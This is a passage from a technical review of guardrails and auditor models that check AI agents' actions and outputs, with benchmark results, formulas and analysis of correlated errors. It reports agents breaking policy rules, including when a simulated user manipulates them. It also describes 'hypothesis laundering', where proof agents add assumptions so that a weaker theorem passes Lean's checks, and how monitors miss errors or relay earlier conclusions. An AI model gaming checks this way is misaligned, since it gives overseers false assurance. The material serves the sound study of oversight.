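Several systems use a language model to prepare a check and leave the verdict, or most of it, to code. GuardAgent (Xiang et al., 2024) is an early example. A person states a safety request in plain language, a language model writes code to test the other agent's behaviour against it, and running that code produces the verdict. If the request is that only doctors may open diagnosis records, the code could look up the user's role and the record type in a list of permissions.

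Running such code costs almost nothing, but writing it takes a model call. The model may also write a different check each time, which leaves room for error. Hong, She and colleagues (2026) therefore class GuardAgent as a probabilistic safeguard in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*. A developer can reduce the problem by reviewing the code once, saving it and reusing it.

*SHIELDAGENT* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) does more of its work in advance, starting from policy documents such as the EU AI Act or a company handbook. GPT-4o extracts each policy with its definitions, scope and source reference, and translates the policies into logical rules. The rules consist of statements that are either true or false at a given moment, such as "the user has confirmed the deletion". GPT-4o then repeatedly corrects the rules, splits compound ones and merges duplicates. Human experts may review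 the result. Finally, the system groups the rules by the action they govern, so that a purchase doesn't trigger the rules on deleting data.

ShieldAgent receives each action the protected agent proposes, along with the agent's current observation and the history of earlier steps. It retrieves the relevant rules, uses models and other tools to decide which statements are true, and runs code to test the rules. It returns a verdict of safe or unsafe, a list of broken rules and an explanation.

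The verdict depends on weights, which the system learns from real or simulated cases. ShieldAgent gives each situation a probability proportional to exp(*s*), where *s* is the sum of the weights of the rules that the situation satisfies. It compares the situation in which the agent acts with the one in which it doesn't, and allows the action if

P(act) − P(don't act) ≥ ε,

where ε is a threshold that the user sets. Suppose the only relevant rule says that the agent may delete data only after the user confirms, the rule's weight is 2, and the user has not confirmed. Deleting breaks the rule and gives exp(0) = 1, while holding back satisfies it and gives exp(2) ≈ 7.4. The two probabilities are therefore 0.12 and 0.88, and the difference is −0.76. With ε set at −0.1, ShieldAgent blocks the deletion. If the rule's weight were only 0.1, the difference would be −0.05 and the deletion would go ahead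 even though it breaks the rule.

The formula always gives the same answer for the same weights and truth values, so the last step can be replayed from a log of those values. But a model can still misjudge whether the user confirmed. ShieldAgent identified 90.1% of the broken rules, with a false-alarm rate of 4.8%, on a test set its own team built from attacks on web agents. If those rates applied to single actions and one action in 100 were unsafe, about five out of six flags would be mistaken. Chen and colleagues also report 64.7% fewer calls to commercial models and 58.2% less running time, but these relative savings don't give the price of a check.

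According to Hong and colleagues, Agent-C (2025) constrains the order of an agent's tool calls using temporal logic, a notation for stating what must happen before or after something else. A typical rule blocks every other tool until the user has logged in. The program takes the rule and the sequence of calls so far as input, and it has to store only whether the login has succeeded. The same request to cancel a ticket is a violation before the login and acceptable after it, so a check that inspects each call in isolation would miss the difference. In a cell-labelling workflow, such a rule could require the agent to remove poor-quality cells before it forms clusters, but it could not verify that the agent removed the right ones.

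Rules about the order of steps work best on tool calls, which leave a clear trace. Hong and colleagues could not enforce a rule that an airline agent must ask for the customer's details before the trip details, probably because both steps happen in conversation. Splitting the booking between two agents that work in sequence would enforce the rule but require redesigning the system. They also say temporal logic takes more work to build than simple checks on single calls.

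### How many rules fit into code?

Hong and colleagues counted how many of an agent's safety and security rules could be enforced by ordinary code. They call such checks symbolic guardrails. Most inspect a tool call before it runs, for instance to confirm that the ticket an agent is about to cancel belongs to the customer who is asking. Others require the user to press a confirmation button, or replace the agent's summary of a transaction with a fixed template.

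The count covered three benchmarks. Hong and colleagues removed statements that were not rules for the agent and classified the remaining 126 by hand.

| Benchmark | Type of agent | Rules that code can enforce |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench | Airline customer service | 42 of 51 (82%) |
| CAR-bench | Voice assistant in a car | 17 of 18 (94%) |
| MedAgentBench | Assistant for medical records | 34 of 57 (60%) |
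| All three | | 93 of 126 (74%) |

Of the 93 enforceable rules, 88 needed only simple checks. The other five, all from MedAgentBench, needed temporal logic or a way to track where sensitive information goes. Rules about tone, bans on unsupported statements and rules that call for common sense were not enforceable. Catching unsupported statements is close to the purpose of a scientific auditor, so the 74% is weak evidence of how much of a biological audit could become code.

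The benchmarks were also unusually well suited to deterministic checks. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks for agent safety and security and found that 49 gave the agent no safety rules. Only seven, including the airline and car benchmarks, stated rules precise enough to verify. MedAgentBench had no safety policy, so language models wrote one for the study. A hospital's own policy might contain more rules that depend on clinical judgement.

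Hong and colleagues then built the checks and ran the agents with and without them. The agents' instructions contained the full policy in both conditions.

| Benchmark and model | Runs that broke a rule without checks | Task success without checks | Task success with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| τ²-Bench, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| CAR-bench, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
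| MedAgentBench, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

With the checks on, no run broke an enforceable rule. This was true by design, because the same code defined violations and blocked them. The more useful safety result is how often the agents broke rules that were in their instructions. Those figures may be somewhat too high for τ²-Bench and MedAgentBench, because some checks needed extra information, such as the customer's identity, and a run counted as unsafe if the agent could not supply it.

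Task success matters because a guardrail that blocks too much can make an agent useless, as the Goal-Autopilot script did with a weak model. Here, task success rose in all four comparisons. The gains on CAR-bench and MedAgentBench were statistically significant, but those on τ²-Bench, which has only 50 tasks, could be due to chance. Hong and colleagues read the agents' runs and suggest that the error messages helped, because a blocked agent learned which rule it had broken and could try something else instead of finishing with the wrong result.

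How much the checks improved success on MedAgentBench depends on the baseline. In the benchmark's original design, the agent writes its own web requests to the records system, and GPT-5 succeeded on 64% of tasks and broke a rule in 39% of runs. Hong and colleagues replaced these requests with eight specific tools, which lowered violations to 23% and success to 59% before any checks were added. Adding the checks raised success to 67%, which is not significantly better than the original 64%. On these tasks, the checks prevented violations without measurably reducing success, but the evidence that they improve success is weaker than it appears in the table.

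Hong and colleagues also implemented only 23 of MedAgentBench's 34 enforceable rules. The benchmark already enforced one, and the other ten needed medical knowledge that the team didn't have, such as the right dosage units for each drug. A hospital would most want a reliable check for those ten, but they should be coded only after a clinician has written out the correct values.

The checks made the most difference in 50 further tasks in which a simulated user tried to manipulate the medical agent into breaking a rule. Without checks, GPT-5 broke a rule in 62% of these runs, even with the eight specific tools. Because the checks are code, a message that may persuade the model doesn't change what they compare.

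### Letting code find what a model must judge

Many audits need both kinds of check, and code can at least select what the model has to check. *Hypothesis-Disciplined Multi-Agent Automated Formalization of Asymptotic Statistical Theory* (Wei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an auditor that works this way in mathematics. The paper's agents translate theorems from a statistics textbook into Lean, a programming language for computer-checked proofs.

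Lean confirms that a proof establishes the theorem as the agents wrote it down, but not that this theorem matches the one in the book. An agent that gets stuck can add the missing step to the theorem as an assumption, and Lean will then accept the proof of a weaker result. Wei and colleagues call this hypothesis laundering, and their auditor uses seven checks to look for it.

| Check | What code does | What the auditor model decides |
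|---|---|---|
| Unfinished proofs | Searches for "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof | Nothing |
| Axioms | Lists the basic principles that each proof relies on | Nothing |
| The theorem's assumptions | Reports every change | Whether the book supports each one |
| The conclusion | Reports every change | Whether it is equivalent to the book's |
| Technical constraints on the objects involved | Reports every change | Whether the book or Lean requires them |
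| Definitions | Reports every change | Whether each part has a basis in the book |
| All assumptions together | Nothing | Whether they can all hold at once |

Code compares each new version of the theorem and the definitions it uses with a saved copy to find changes. The auditor also keeps a reference document with an entry for every assumption. An entry may quote the book, cite a sentence that implies the assumption, or explain why Lean needs it. Code reports any assumption that has no entry and rejects "implicit in book" as a justification. But it only matches names against the document, so the model must still decide whether a quotation supports the assumption.

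One theorem gives a lower limit on any estimator's worst-case error. It covers every "bowl-shaped" loss function, a broad class of formulas for penalizing errors. While proving it, the agents added four assumptions that aren't in the book. One required the penalty to grow without limit as the error grows. A penalty that is always zero counts as bowl-shaped but doesn't grow, so the new theorem covered fewer cases than the original. The new theorem still passed Lean's checks, with no unfinished proofs and no unusual axioms. The auditor flagged all four assumptions, and the agents found a proof that didn't need them.

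In another case, the agents moved two unsupported assumptions out of the theorem and into the definitions of the terms it used. Lean again accepted everything. The auditor found the assumptions when it compared the definitions with the book. A check of the theorem's text alone would have missed them.

Wei and colleagues use these cases to illustrate the method, and they don't measure how many such errors it misses or how many sound assumptions it flags. The final library contains about 80,700 lines of code, and the auditor found no unsupported assumptions left in its five main theorems. That is reassuring, but it comes partly from the model whose judgement is in question. Human reviewers also audited the proofs.

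The same arrangement could suit a biological analysis. Code could save the quality thresholds, the number of clusters and the list of excluded samples at the start, then alert the auditor whenever the generator changes any of them. This would expose the unreported retries that Ang and colleagues warn about. The auditor model would still have to judge whether a new threshold was reasonable.

### When policy becomes rules

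A coded check can be no better than its translation of the written policy. Hong and colleagues give an example from the airline benchmark, where the agent may not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. Code can't reliably recognize an explicit request, so they suggest a cruder rule that blocks the compensation tool until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". This rule is easy to enforce, but it blocks compensation for a customer who writes "I'd like my money back". It also doesn't stop the agent from promising a voucher in a message without calling the tool. Hong and colleagues present the choice of wording as a trade-off between the cost of a check and the remaining risk, which means the developer who writes the check may end up setting policy.

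Some policies are too inconsistent to translate into code. Hong and colleagues tried to infer the rules behind CRMArena-Pro, a benchmark for sales agents, from its expected answers. In one task the agent should refuse, for privacy reasons, to say whether a potential customer counts as qualified, but in another it should answer almost the same question. No single rule fits both, so someone has to decide what the policy is before anyone can code it.

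Language models introduce further mistakes when they do the translating. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the rules ShieldAgent extracts may be inaccurate or too vague to test, and that correcting them one at a time can introduce contradictions. ShieldAgent weights its rules partly for this reason, since enforcing every rule absolutely would cause many false alarms. A low weight makes a bad rule less harmful, but it also weakens any good rule that receives one. In the MedAgentBench study, the models that wrote the policy invented some requirements that the agent's tools could not meet, and Hong and colleagues had to remove them by hand.

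Informal rules also leave out details that a formal check needs. A textbook can use the phrase "a measurable function" and leave the exact conditions to the reader, but Wei and colleagues point out that a formal version must have one meaning. The same is true of a biological rule such as "the cluster must express the marker genes". LICT's version had to specify how many genes and in what share of the cells, and those thresholds led it to reject labels that were probably right.

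An error in translating a sentence into a rule affects every case of the same kind, whereas a model's errors vary more from run to run. A bad rule therefore does more damage until someone notices it, but it is also easier to find and fix permanently. ShieldAgent and the Lean auditor keep the original sentence next to each rule so that a reviewer can compare the two. Tests should cover cases near the edge of the rule as well as obvious ones. For the compensation rule, edge cases would include customers who ask for a refund in other words, customers who mention compensation only to decline it, and agents that promise money without using the tool.

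## What does an auditor model need to see?

An auditor model can use only what it learned in training and what the developer gives it. For a judgement check, the developer usually writes a prompt with five parts. For the fibroblast label, those parts might look like this.

| Part of the prompt | Content |
|---|---|
| Task | Name the cell type of this cluster from human fat tissue |
| Output | "Fibroblast" |
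| Evidence | How active the marker genes are in this cluster and in known cell types |
| Criteria | No other cell type fits the markers better |
| Form of the verdict | "Supported", "not supported" or "cannot tell", with the genes that decided it |

The wording of the criteria can determine whether the check works. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), three models rated explanations of refused requests. They gave 84% to 89% of the explanations at least 4 out of 5 for correctness, and these ratings barely separated useful explanations from useless ones. The same prompt asked whether the request would succeed if the person changed exactly the facts the explanation named. On that question, two of the three models rated the useful explanation higher in more than nine out of ten comparisons. For a cell label, the equivalent question is whether fibroblasts would show these particular markers,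 rather than whether the annotation is "correct".

### The same auditor with and without the source

In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) measured how much the evidence matters by giving the same auditor model the same prompt with and without the evidence. In one example, a user asked an assistant the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and answered that they didn't contain enough information to determine the cost. This answer sounds careful and shows no sign of a mistake, and when the auditor saw only the answer, it found no error in any of three runs. When it also saw the passages, it flagged the answer, because the first passage gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot, and possibly as much as $500.

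The table shows results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the main auditor in the study. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of sound outputs that the auditor passes, so random guessing scores 0.5.

| Output checked | Evidence withheld | Balanced accuracy without it | Balanced accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual claims (LLM-AggreFact) | Source document | 0.575 | 0.795 |
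| Sentences in news summaries (FRANK) | News article | 0.565 | 0.769 |
| Answers to questions (HaluEval) | Supporting facts | 0.645 | 0.852 |
| Replies in a dialogue (HaluEval) | Supporting facts | 0.614 | 0.639 |
| Summaries of long documents (HaluEval) | Source document | 0.689 | 0.700 |

A more expensive model didn't make up for the missing evidence. On the factual claims, Kumar and colleagues also tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which costs 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini 2.5 Flash. All three models scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it.

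Without evidence, an auditor may flag too much. On the news summaries, Gemini caught 93% of the faulty sentences without the article but also flagged 80% of the correct ones. Giving it the article helped by cutting the false-alarm rate to 31%, though the detection rate also fell, to 84%.

The effect on detection is less certain. A small model matched the auditor's complaints to the 562 known errors in a set of 400 answers. By that count, the auditor found 366 errors without the source and 514 with it. By a stricter method, which compared quoted words, it found 95% of the errors without the source and 92% with it. No person checked the matching, so the results in the table are stronger evidence, except those for the news summaries, which also relied on the small model. In translations from English into German and Russian, showing the auditor the English source text lowered its detection rate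 by 7 and 11 percentage points, respectively.

### How much evidence is enough?

The auditor needs only a small part of the source if that part is well chosen. For 166 answers, Kumar and colleagues gave it only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the text. It found 90.8% of the errors, compared with 92.7% when it had the whole source. False alarms rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer. When the auditor received everything except those sentences, false alarms nearly tripled.

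Numbering the source sentences and requiring a citation for every objection reduced false alarms to 2.88 per answer and barely affected detection. An explicit list of requirements for the answer also prevented many false alarms. But asking the auditor to restate a long document before judging a summary of it lowered balanced accuracy from 0.700 to 0.665, even though most of the restatements were faithful.

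Giving the auditor the wrong source did more harm than adding unrelated documents to the right one. Placing the right source among ten unrelated documents lowered the detection rate by 5 percentage points. When the auditor instead received the source for a different question, it raised 20.9 false alarms per error-free answer, compared with 12.4 when it had no source. An auditor checking biological outputs could likewise raise false alarms if given a marker table from the wrong tissue or species.

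A correct answer can also mislead the auditor if it is only one of several acceptable answers. When Kumar and colleagues added a human-written summary to the news article, the false-alarm rate rose from 31% to 70%. They suggest that the auditor treated faithful sentences as unsupported if the human summary left them out. The reference answer helped on questions with a single correct answer. Cell labels are probably more like the summaries, since "pericyte" and the broader "mural cell" can both be right for the same cluster. An auditor given one expert's label might therefore reject the other label.

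An auditor with the right evidence may not need to be a large language model. Across 390 answers, a small model that tests whether one statement follows from another found about as many errors as Gemini and raised a quarter fewer false alarms. But it failed on summaries that paraphrased their source, flagging 92% of the correct ones.

### When bad objections enter the loop

In a block-and-revise loop, the generator acts on the auditor's mistakes. Kumar and colleagues tested this with instructions whose requirements a program can verify, such as length and format. The generators, two small open models, initially met 84% of the requirements. After one round of revision, the results depended on what the generator received:

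- objections from an auditor that had not seen the instructions: 70%
- only a request to revise: 87%
- objections from an auditor that had seen the instructions: 88%
- the program's own list of failed requirements: 90%

The uninformed auditor's objections led the generators to fix 90 requirements they had failed but break 331 they had met. When the process ran for three rounds on a subset of the responses, the share of requirements met fell from 85% to 68%.

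Few developers would hide the whole task from an auditor, but many show it the user's request without the other rules the generator must follow. The share still fell by 8 percentage points in one round under that arrangement. On factual questions, an auditor that saw the question but not the source lowered the share of correct answers from 77% to 73%. Just asking for a revision lowered it to 74%, so most of the loss probably came from revising. The generator there was Llama-3.1-8B, and a stronger one might resist bad objections better.

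Kumar and colleagues at the company Hosho wrote down 83 numerical predictions before running their experiments. They tested 81, and only 32 met their thresholds. Most of the failed predictions were about the exact size of effects or the theory behind them, but showing the auditor the source usually helped.

### Evidence and the agent's own account

*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) measures separately how much the evidence and the agent's reasoning help an auditor. Ghafouri inserted one error into each of a set of correct runs on MedAgentBench, the medical-records benchmark. Six open-weight models then judged 416 faulty runs and the correct versions. The last two columns show how much more often the models flagged the faulty version than the correct one, in percentage points.

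| What the auditors saw | Correct runs flagged | Difference when the error left the final answer unchanged | Difference when it changed the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | 54% | −1 | 0 |
| The agent's tool calls as well | 39% | 46 | 16 |
| The data returned by the records system as well | 7% | 81 | 68 |
| The agent's reasoning as well | 6% | 81 | 59 |

An auditor that sees only the answer can't notice that the agent skipped a required blood test, because the answer is the same either way. Giving the auditor the patient data helped most. Adding the agent's reasoning didn't improve overall performance, and it lowered the detection of misreported clinical values by 18 percentage points, perhaps because a fluent explanation makes a wrong number look right.

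### Checking a conclusion or relaying it

An auditor that checks a conclusion bases its verdict on the evidence, while one that relays the conclusion repeats what an earlier agent decided, whatever the evidence shows. The two are hard to tell apart when the earlier agent is right, because both produce correct verdicts.

Arslan (2026), in *Audit Without Verification*, tested an auditor on a simulated supply chain. Six agents handled successive steps, from certifying raw materials to receiving goods at a shop. A fault, either a quantity that contradicted earlier records or a missing document, entered at one of the first five steps. Each agent reported whether it had noticed a problem, what kind of problem it was, where it probably began and what the agent had observed. The auditor read these reports and the initial documentation, then had to name the step where the fault had entered.

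Arslan then deleted only the clause "Suspected origin: step N" from the reports. The table shows how often the main auditor, Qwen3-30B, named the true step. A suggestion counts as right if at least one agent named the true step.

| Model running the six agents | Their suggestion | Accuracy with the clause | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | Wrong | 4.1% | 45.2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Right | 70.5% | 55.7% |
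| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Wrong | 8.7% | 35.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Right | 80.6% | 71.6% |

A wrong suggestion made the auditor far less accurate than random guessing, which would pick the true step out of five 20% of the time. When the same auditor read the original documentation instead of the reports, it found the true step in 60.3% of the GPT-4.1 mini runs where the suggestion was wrong, so it was capable of the task.

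Three other auditors had the same weakness. Results for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite were close to those for Qwen. When the suggestion was wrong, removing the clause raised GPT-5's accuracy by 8.5 and 23.1 percentage points on the two sets of runs, and Claude Sonnet 5's by 30.5 and 39.0. In a second simulation, a software delivery chain, the gains with Qwen were even larger, at 47.7 and 61.1 points. Removing a correct suggestion did not measurably reduce accuracy there, probably because the remaining records were enough to find the fault.

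Whether removing the clause improves overall accuracy depends on how often the suggestions are wrong. If *p* is the share of wrong suggestions, the change for the GPT-4.1 mini runs is

41.2*p* − 14.7(1 − *p*) percentage points,

which is positive when *p* is above about 26%. The corresponding figure for Claude Haiku 4.5 is about 25%. Its suggestions were wrong in about 27% of runs, so its overall accuracy hardly changed.

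Arslan also tested runs with no fault, using a prompt that told the auditor there might be nothing to find. In 7,996 such runs where all six agents stayed silent, the auditor accused nobody. But when an agent had raised a false alarm, the auditor named an innocent party in 34.4% of the GPT-4.1 mini runs and 62.6% of the Claude Haiku 4.5 runs. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the auditor reported a fault in about 75% of these false-alarm runs but in only 40% of the runs that had a fault.

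The experiment first tested whether wording about shared responsibility makes agents report fewer problems as the number of companies in the chain grows. The results did not support that hypothesis. The comparison with and without the clause was an exploratory follow-up. Arslan later repeated it with both versions mixed in a single run and got nearly the same results. He set the protocols for GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 5 and the software chain before collecting the data. Both chains are simulations, so the size of the effect in a working system is unknown.

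A developer can test any auditor for relaying by giving it the same evidence with two contradictory conclusions. If the auditor approves both, it is relaying. The test needs several runs per case because verdicts can change by chance.

### Turning claims into procedures

An auditor can also gather its own evidence. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns claims about a finished task into procedures, runs them and records what happened. Language models fill six roles, and ordinary code computes the verdict from their results.

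The first model breaks the agent's work into separate claims. A second lists the conditions that must hold for each claim, and a third looks for conditions that are missing or too strict. For each condition, a fourth model proposes a procedure, such as running a test or inspecting a file. A fifth carries it out and saves the result. A sixth reviews whether the procedure was suitable and whether the fifth model followed it. A crash or a failed review never counts as evidence in the agent's favour.

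The model that lists the conditions the final result must meet is given only the task and basic information about the starting files, not the agent's work or its account of that work. The agent therefore can't get it to treat passing a few supplied tests as enough when the task requires more.

Sun and colleagues tested the system on 445 recorded runs from Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. There were five runs for each of 89 tasks, and the system had to pick a successful run for each task. It did so for 80 tasks. LLM-as-a-Verifier, which scores runs by reading their transcripts, did so for 74 with the same language model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Only 36 tasks had both successful and failed runs. Among those, the system picked a successful run for 30 tasks and LLM-as-a-Verifier for 24.

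Sun and colleagues tested their own system. Its margin over LLM-as-a-Verifier is smaller when measured against that method's best published result, about 78 tasks with a different model. When the system ranked several runs equally at the top, they counted the task as a success if any of those runs had passed, which could inflate the result. The test measures how well the system chooses among runs, so it doesn't give a detection rate or a false-alarm rate. The checks took tens of minutes per run.

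The saved procedures make the verdicts easier to inspect. In one task, an agent had to write fast code for a matrix calculation, and the benchmark accepted its solution. Agent-as-a-Verifier tried thousands of matrices and found one on which the code gave a wrong answer, so anyone can check the verdict by rerunning the code on that matrix.

An auditor can run a check correctly and still repeat the agent's conclusion if the reference data came from the agent. The system made this mistake in a task where the agent had to rank documents by similarity and report the fifth. The agent ranked them wrongly, and the auditor confirmed the answer by consulting that ranking. In another task, the auditor checked a recovered database against the agent's repaired copy.

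### What to show a biological auditor, and when

These experiments didn't use biological data, so applying them to cell labels is an inference. They suggest giving the auditor the measurements and source records first and the generator's conclusion later:

1. Give the auditor the cluster's gene activity, the tissue and species, the quality-control figures and the relevant database records, each with an identifier.
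2. Ask which cell types fit the evidence, and save the answer.
3. Reveal the generator's label, and ask which genes support or contradict it.
4. If the two disagree, show the generator's reasoning to find out where they diverged.

The auditor should not block every label that differs from its own, because that would cause many false alarms. Even when the suggestion in Arslan's supply chain was right, an auditor that hadn't seen it named the true step only 56% to 72% of the time. The third step lets the auditor reconsider with both answers in view, and the saved answer shows whether it changed its answer because of a particular gene or only because it saw the label. Arslan similarly recommends putting observations and conclusions in separate fields so that a system can hide the conclusions from the auditor. Nobody has tested whether the four-step order catches more errors.

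The generator's reasoning is more useful for tracing an error than for deciding whether there is one. In *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), models that had to find the step where an agent went wrong needed to see its reasoning. *Solver Agent* (2026) describes a theoretical physics system that gives its reviewer the full record but tries to keep the review independent. The reviewer of each result works in a separate context, restates the claim in its own terms and tries to derive the result by another route.

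A single-cell dataset is usually too large for a prompt, so code has to select the evidence. It should take the marker genes directly from the data, because the generator's report may omit a gene that contradicts the label. The results on source selection suggest that a short extract can be enough if it includes the genes that distinguish the likely cell types, such as fibroblasts and pericytes in fat tissue. Selecting evidence this way won't remove errors that the generator and auditor share, because the auditor may independently choose "fibroblast" for the same bad reason.

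The developer can't fully hide some conclusions from the auditor. To check a claim that a gene makes a tumour resistant to a drug, for example, the auditor has to know the gene and the drug. But the developer can ask an open question instead, such as what effect the gene has on the tumour's response to the drug. The developer can also withhold the generator's stated confidence, its arguments and any approval from other agents until the auditor has recorded what the evidence shows.

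## Do auditors share the generators' blind spots?

An auditor can have all the evidence it needs and still pass a wrong output because it makes the same mistake as the generator. Engineers encountered such shared errors long before language models existed, when they tried to make software safer by running several versions of a program at once.

In N-version programming, separate programmers write N programs from the same specification. The programs all receive the same input, and the system uses the majority result. Two programs are enough if the system can stop safely when they disagree. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) gives the example of the Airbus A310, where two programs control the wing's slats and flaps and the system disconnects if their results differ by too much. A generator and an auditor that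 can block its output form a similar arrangement, which also fails when both go wrong on the same case. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with many versions of a program again, now that language models can write them cheaply.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

The case for N-version programming rested on the assumption that independently written programs fail independently. To test this, Knight and Leveson asked students at two universities in Virginia and California to write programs from the same specification without discussing them with one another. Each program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson ran the 27 programs on the same million randomly generated cases and compared the results with those of a reference program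 that had already passed several million tests.

The 27 programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average program failed on about 7 cases in 10,000. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, when their individual failure rates would have led to only about 126 such cases if their failures had been independent. On two cases, eight programs failed at once.

Copying is unlikely to explain the shared faults, because all those that Knight and Leveson examined occurred at both universities. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at a computer's limited precision. Several programmers, when testing whether three points lay on a straight line, allowed for an angle of 0 degrees but forgot 180. About half of all the faults occurred in two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest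 that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places. Ordinary testing may also remove one-off slips but leave common misconceptions.

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and three of his former students rejected the experiment. Knight and Leveson quote their objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics argued that the students had followed no rigorous development method, that the testing was inadequate, and that the problem was too small to allow very different solutions. They also cited their own study of six programs, in which the programmers removed 82 faults before acceptance and only one pair was identical.

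Knight and Leveson replied that counting identical faults is the wrong test, because two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They found no sign that the six-program study had tested for independence. Their own programs had also failed less often than those in the critics' earlier experiments for which failure rates were available. Their best answer was a replication by a NASA-led group that included one of the critics. The group analysed 20 programs written with a method close to the one the critics recommended, and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

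The critics were right that the programs were small, at a few hundred lines each, but Knight and Leveson had limited their conclusion to this one application. They claimed that engineers who assume independence will overestimate the combined system's reliability, not that N-version programming was useless. Anyone who multiplies a generator's error rate by an auditor's published miss rate makes the same mistake.

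### The arithmetic of shared errors

The errors that survive an audit depend on two numbers:

remaining error = generator's error rate × auditor's miss rate on those errors.

Here "remaining error" means the share of all submitted outputs that are faulty and still pass. Suppose a generator gets 10% of its outputs wrong and the auditor misses 20% of those errors. The remaining error is then 2%. A second auditor that also misses 20% of errors, independently of the first, lowers it to 0.4%.

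Suppose 10% of the generator's outputs are wrong, and the auditor always misses half of these errors because it shares the generator's blind spots. Those missed errors make up 5% of all outputs. The auditor also misses 20% of the remaining errors, which adds 1%, so 6% of all outputs are wrong and still pass. A second auditor with the same blind spots can help only with that 1%.

| | No auditor | One auditor | Two auditors |
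|---|---|---|---|
| No shared errors | 10% | 2% | 0.4% |
| Half the errors shared and always missed | 10% | 6% | 5.2% |

In general, if *e* is the generator's error rate, *s* the share of its errors that the auditors share, *m* the miss rate on the rest and *k* the number of auditors, then

remaining error = *e*(*s* + (1 − *s*)*m*ᵏ).

As *k* grows, the second term approaches zero while the first stays the same, so in this example adding more similar auditors cannot bring the remaining error below 5%.

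A good test result can mislead a developer. If the developer plants errors in sound outputs and the auditor misses 20% of them, the formula gives an expected remaining error of 2%. But the planted errors may be ones the generator would never make, and in this example the auditor misses 60% of the generator's own errors.

### What a correlated auditor still catches

Even so, lowering the error rate from 10% to 6% is a real improvement. The 27 programs were also much more reliable together than alone, despite their shared faults. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, calculated how often a majority vote among three of them would fail. A single program failed on about 70 cases in 100,000 and the vote on about 3.7, or 19 times less often. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, the vote would have failed about 640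 times less often than a single program.

The size of the benefit from voting is hard to predict. In the NASA data, voting reduced failures by a factor of 2 to 64, depending on which sensor faults the test simulated. Better programs tended to gain more from voting in the first experiment but less in the NASA one. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that it is very difficult, and perhaps impossible, to tell in advance which trend a new system will follow. An auditor's developer likewise has to measure how much the auditor's errors overlap with the generator's.

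### How often do language models agree on a wrong answer?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how much the errors of hundreds of language models overlap, using answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, HuggingFace and Helm. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong. Excluding questions that either model got right prevents two accurate models from looking similar just because both are usually correct.

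| | HuggingFace (349 models) | Helm (71 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement if wrong answers were random | 12.7% | 33.3% |
| Average agreement measured | 42.3% | 60% |
| Increase if both models come from the same company | 6.6 points | 2.2 points |
| Increase if both have the same base architecture | 7.6 points | not available |
| Increase if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average | 5.0 points | 13.5 points |

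On Helm, an auditor from a different company would have agreed with the generator's wrong answers only about 2 percentage points less often. Accuracy mattered far more there, which is awkward for developers because they want both the generator and the auditor to be accurate. Models from different companies can also be very similar. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, chose the same option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

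The comparison with random answers probably exaggerates how alike the models are. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even unrelated models will often choose the same one. If the official answer to a question is wrong, two good models will appear to share an error when both are right. This could explain part of the link between accuracy and shared errors.

Agreement on wrong answers is only one part of an auditor's miss rate. Suppose an auditor answers each question itself and passes the generator's answer if the two match. It misses an error only if it is also wrong and also chooses the same wrong answer:

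miss rate = P(auditor wrong, given generator wrong) × P(same answer, given both wrong).

If the auditor is wrong on 50% of the questions that the generator gets wrong, and the two give the same wrong answer on 60% of those, the auditor misses 30% of the generator's errors. The 50% is invented, and an auditor that reads evidence might miss fewer.

Kim and colleagues tested judges that counted an answer as correct if it matched their own. Each judge overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, in some cases most strongly for models from its own company. It underestimated stronger models because it marked their correct answers wrong whenever its own answer was wrong. An auditor with these biases would let through errors from weaker models and raise false alarms about stronger ones.

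### Judges score similar models higher

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, looked at judges that grade written answers. They first needed a measure of how similar two models are that doesn't simply reward accuracy. Their measure, CAPA, is

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where the expected agreement is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. By chance, both are right on 64% of the questions and choose the same wrong option on about 1.3%, so the expected agreement is about 65%. If they actually agree on 80%, their similarity is (0.80 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or about 0.42. A score of 0 means that they agree no more than their accuracies imply. The full version uses the probability that each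 model gives to every option, so it also registers near-misses.

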